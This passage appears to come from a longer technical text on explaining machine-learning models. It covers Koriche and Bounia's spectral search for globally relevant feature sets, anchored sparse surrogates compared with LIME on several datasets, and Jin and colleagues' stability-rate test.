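SPEX and ProxySPEX both describe the model on texts with about half their words missing. For other product distributions, one can use a basis that fits the distribution. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) proves a guarantee for a search that uses such a basis. Each feature may have up to c values, all with positive probability. Each feature gets its own orthonormal functions, the first of which is constant, and products of these functions form the full basis. With two values per feature, this is the biased Fourier basis.

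Their explanation is a set K of at most k features that largely determines the model's label, which is +1 or −1. To measure how well K does this, draw an input x at random. Then draw a second input that agrees with x on K and is random elsewhere. The global relevance error is the probability that the model labels the two differently. Koriche and Bounia prove that it equals

(1 − Σ f̂(S)²)/2, summed over the sets S inside K,

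with f̂(S) now the coefficients in the adapted basis. (With more than two values per feature, a set can have several coefficients, and the sum includes them all.) For the model z₁z₂ with keep probability 3/4, the constant and φ₁ have squared coefficients of 1/16 and 3/16. Knowing z₁ alone therefore leaves an error of (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. This is right, because the labels differ exactly when two independent draws of z₂ differ, which has probability 2 · 3/4 · 1/4.

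The best K is therefore the one that contains the most squared weight, and finding it requires the large coefficients. The search for them extends Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for uniform masks. It goes through the features in order and decides whether each belongs to S. After each decision, it estimates the total squared weight of all the sets still possible and abandons the branch if the estimate is below θ²/2, where θ is the desired accuracy. By Parseval's identity, the squared weights of a ±1 model sum to 1, so few branches can remain at any stage.

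As with the biased Fourier basis, the averaged quantities can be large, but their variance is at most 1. Koriche and Bounia therefore use the median of means, an estimator whose guarantee requires only a bound on the variance. It splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of 64/θ⁴ samples is off by more than θ²/4 with probability at most 1/4. The median is off by that much only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

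The theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, every coefficient of the result is within θ of the truth after a number of queries of order

(dc/θ⁶) · log(dc/(θδ)).

Reusing samples across branches lowers the query count from dc/θ⁶ to d/θ⁴. The algorithm doesn't need to assume sparsity, but the constants are large. For 50 binary features, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it requires about 130 billion queries. If the user decides in advance to consider only single features and pairs, the low-degree algorithm in the biased basis needs fewer than 10,000 at a keep probability of 3/4. Most of the 130 billion queries are therefore needed to find large coefficients on sets of any size.

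In their experiments, Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the prescribed samples and allowed the relevance error to exceed the optimum by up to 0.35. This is a weak requirement because the error never exceeds 1/2, but the results were much better than required. On nine real datasets with 8 to 20 yes/no features, the method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and was never more than 0.004 from the optimum. A greedy method that adds one feature at a time found the best set in 211 runs. The difference was far greater on parities, because no single feature helps until the set is complete.

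The greedy method, however, took a fraction of a second, while the spectral search with k = 5 took 4 to 41 minutes on the five datasets with tabulated times. Testing every possible input would also have required fewer queries at this scale, since twenty yes/no features have only about a million combinations, while even the reduced sample for k = 3 requires roughly two billion queries. The theorem becomes useful with more features, but at about 60 features Koriche and Bounia report runs of several hours in which no feature passed their threshold.

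Their explanation is also global, so it answers a different question from LIME's. It identifies the features that determine the label on average over random inputs. The local version fixes one input x and asks how often the label stays the same when the features in K stay as they are. That probability is

(1 + f(x) · Σ f̂(S)φ_S(x))/2, again summed over the sets S inside K.

The coefficients now enter with their signs instead of as squares, so many tiny ones can add up. For example, a model might output +1 if all ten words of a text are present and −1 otherwise. Under uniform masks, the empty set is an excellent global explanation, with an error of 0.002, because the label is nearly always −1. But for the intact text, even fixing nine words preserves the label only half the time. A search for large coefficients would find only the constant.

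The local problem is also formally hard. For neural networks and uniform inputs, deciding whether some set of k features reaches a given local relevance is NP^PP-hard. This makes it at least as hard as a class of problems that combine searching with counting, for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. Finding even roughly the smallest such set is also intractable in the worst case.

### Local explanations that match the model at the input

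Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) get around this hardness by optimising an easier quantity and proving that it controls the hard one. They work with tables whose columns they have turned into yes/no features, and a mask entry of −1 means that the answer to that feature has flipped. A mask that flips s features has probability proportional to

e^(−σs).

Here a larger σ makes the masks more local, the opposite of a bandwidth's effect. Each feature independently stays the same with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), as in GLIME-Binomial. The biased Fourier basis is orthonormal under this distribution, but Koriche and colleagues instead fit ordinary mask entries, which are correlated with the constant term and have a Gram matrix far from the identity.

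Their surrogate is linear. It must have at most k non-zero coefficients, including the constant, and must equal the model at the original input, which they call anchoring. In their example, an applicant's loan has an interest rate of 8%. The explanation attributes −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history, which add up to the actual rate. KernelSHAP is also anchored, but it generally gives every feature a non-zero weight.

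Koriche and colleagues scale outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and divide squared errors by 4. For a classifier with labels ±1, an average squared difference between two labels then becomes the share of cases in which they differ. They distinguish two errors:

- The **fidelity error** is the average of (f(z) − g(z))²/4 over all masks.
- The **relevance error** is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over only those masks where the surrogate predicts the same value as at the original input x.

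A low relevance error means that when the surrogate predicts no change, the model's output hardly changes. Unless some weights happen to cancel, the surrogate predicts no change only when every feature it uses stays as it was. Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, but that every anchored explanation with at most k terms satisfies

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error.

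To prove the bound, let A be the set of masks on which the surrogate predicts no change. Because of the anchor, the surrogate equals f(x) on all of A, so its error there equals the error that relevance measures. The fidelity error is therefore at least the probability of A times the relevance error. A includes every mask that keeps all the features the surrogate uses, so A has probability at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k). Dividing the fidelity error by this value gives the bound on the relevance error.

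With k = 5, the factor is 32 for uniform masks, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3, where each feature stays with probability 0.95. The bound holds in only one direction, since an explanation can have low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere.

### Why only the fast algorithm pays for locality

Minimising the fidelity error on a sample is still a search over sets of features. Koriche and colleagues solve it in two ways. The first is an exact solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with some yes/no variables. Its guarantee rests on uniform convergence, which means that one sample estimates the errors of all the permitted explanations well at the same time. If no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, then a surrogate with k terms never predicts more than k, which bounds its error on any mask. The bound is the same wherever the masks fall, so the required sample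 does not depend on σ:

T ≥ (k + 1)⁴/(4ε²) · (16 · log(2d) + log(2/δ)).

For k = 5, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2.9 million queries.

The second method is iterative hard thresholding, a fast approximation. It repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest anchored explanation with at most k terms. To converge, it needs restricted strong convexity, which means the error must rise at some minimum rate whenever a few coefficients move away from their best values. That rate is proportional to the variance of a mask entry, 1/cosh²(σ/2). As the masks become more local, entries rarely change and the error surface flattens. The number of samples needed to measure the rate with the same relative precision is proportional to one over its square, or cosh⁴(σ/2). This factor is 1.6 at σ = 1, 5.7 at σ = 2 and 31 at σ = 3. The lemma treats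 the constant term as if it flipped like the other entries, so the argument seems to need some repair for explanations that include a constant.

Orthonormality is sufficient for a guarantee, but the exact solver shows that it isn't necessary. Orthonormality keeps each coefficient from depending on the other terms, whereas bounding the surrogate's error requires only bounded outputs, a limited family of surrogates, and samples from the distribution used for evaluation. The solver's weights can still shift when k changes, because the anchor makes them depend on one another.

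The bounds are loose in practice. On the Adult census data, an exact-solver explanation had a fidelity error of about 0.15, so the theorem limits its relevance error to 0.73, but the measured error was 0.094. For the fast algorithm, the theorem allows a fidelity error up to about 500 times the best possible at k = 5 and σ = 1, so the bound is vacuous on all 16 datasets tested. Yet the fast algorithm came within 6% of the exact solver on every dataset and took under 0.15 seconds. The solver could rarely prove its answer optimal with more than 69 features.

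### Better fidelity, worse relevance

Koriche and colleagues compared both methods with LIME on small neural networks, using ten inputs per dataset, 5,000 samples, k = 5 and σ = 1. The table gives errors on fresh samples for five of the 16 datasets. The first three are classification tasks.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
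|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver on 14 of the 16 datasets, as expected, since it does not have to satisfy the anchor. It did not match the model's output at the original input in any of the 160 explanations, and for Nomao it was off by 0.78 on average. Its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. The errors vary a lot between inputs, so the consistent direction across datasets is more convincing than the result for any single dataset.

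More data did not help LIME. On four datasets, the anchored methods had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's larger errors to the missing anchor, but the surrogate's failure to match the model at the input cannot be the direct cause. Adding a constant to the surrogate would correct the mismatch without changing the relevance error, because the surrogate would still predict no change on the same masks. The difference must come mainly from which features each method selects.

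The anchor probably affects that selection through the signs of the weights. Without an anchor, a fit to independent features favours those with the largest slopes, whether they support or oppose the prediction. An anchor makes supporting features more useful, because they bring the surrogate closer to the value it must reach at the input. Holding these features fixed also makes the original prediction more likely to persist, which lowers the relevance error. If this is right, a user could improve LIME's relevance by changing how it selects features, without changing its sampling.

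The sampling in this comparison can produce impossible records, because each numerical column becomes four yes/no features, one per quartile, that flip independently. At σ = 1, a given column falls in exactly one quartile in only 40% of samples. With eight such columns, as in California Housing, fewer than one sample in a thousand describes a possible house. The theorems hold for this distribution, but they guarantee nothing about real records near the input.

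### Whether the prediction persists

Jin and colleagues offer a different guarantee, about the selected features rather than the surrogate's weights. They keep only the features that an explanation selects, add up to r of the others at random, and define the stability rate as the share of such additions that leave the predicted class unchanged. In one example, a vision model recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random additions are enough to estimate the stability rate within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the model, the explanation method or the number of features. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with the same confidence at most 5% of possible additions would change it. This guarantee requires no basis or surrogate, so it can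 apply to LIME without modification. An explanation can pass the test even if its weights are badly wrong, because the test uses only the list of selected features.
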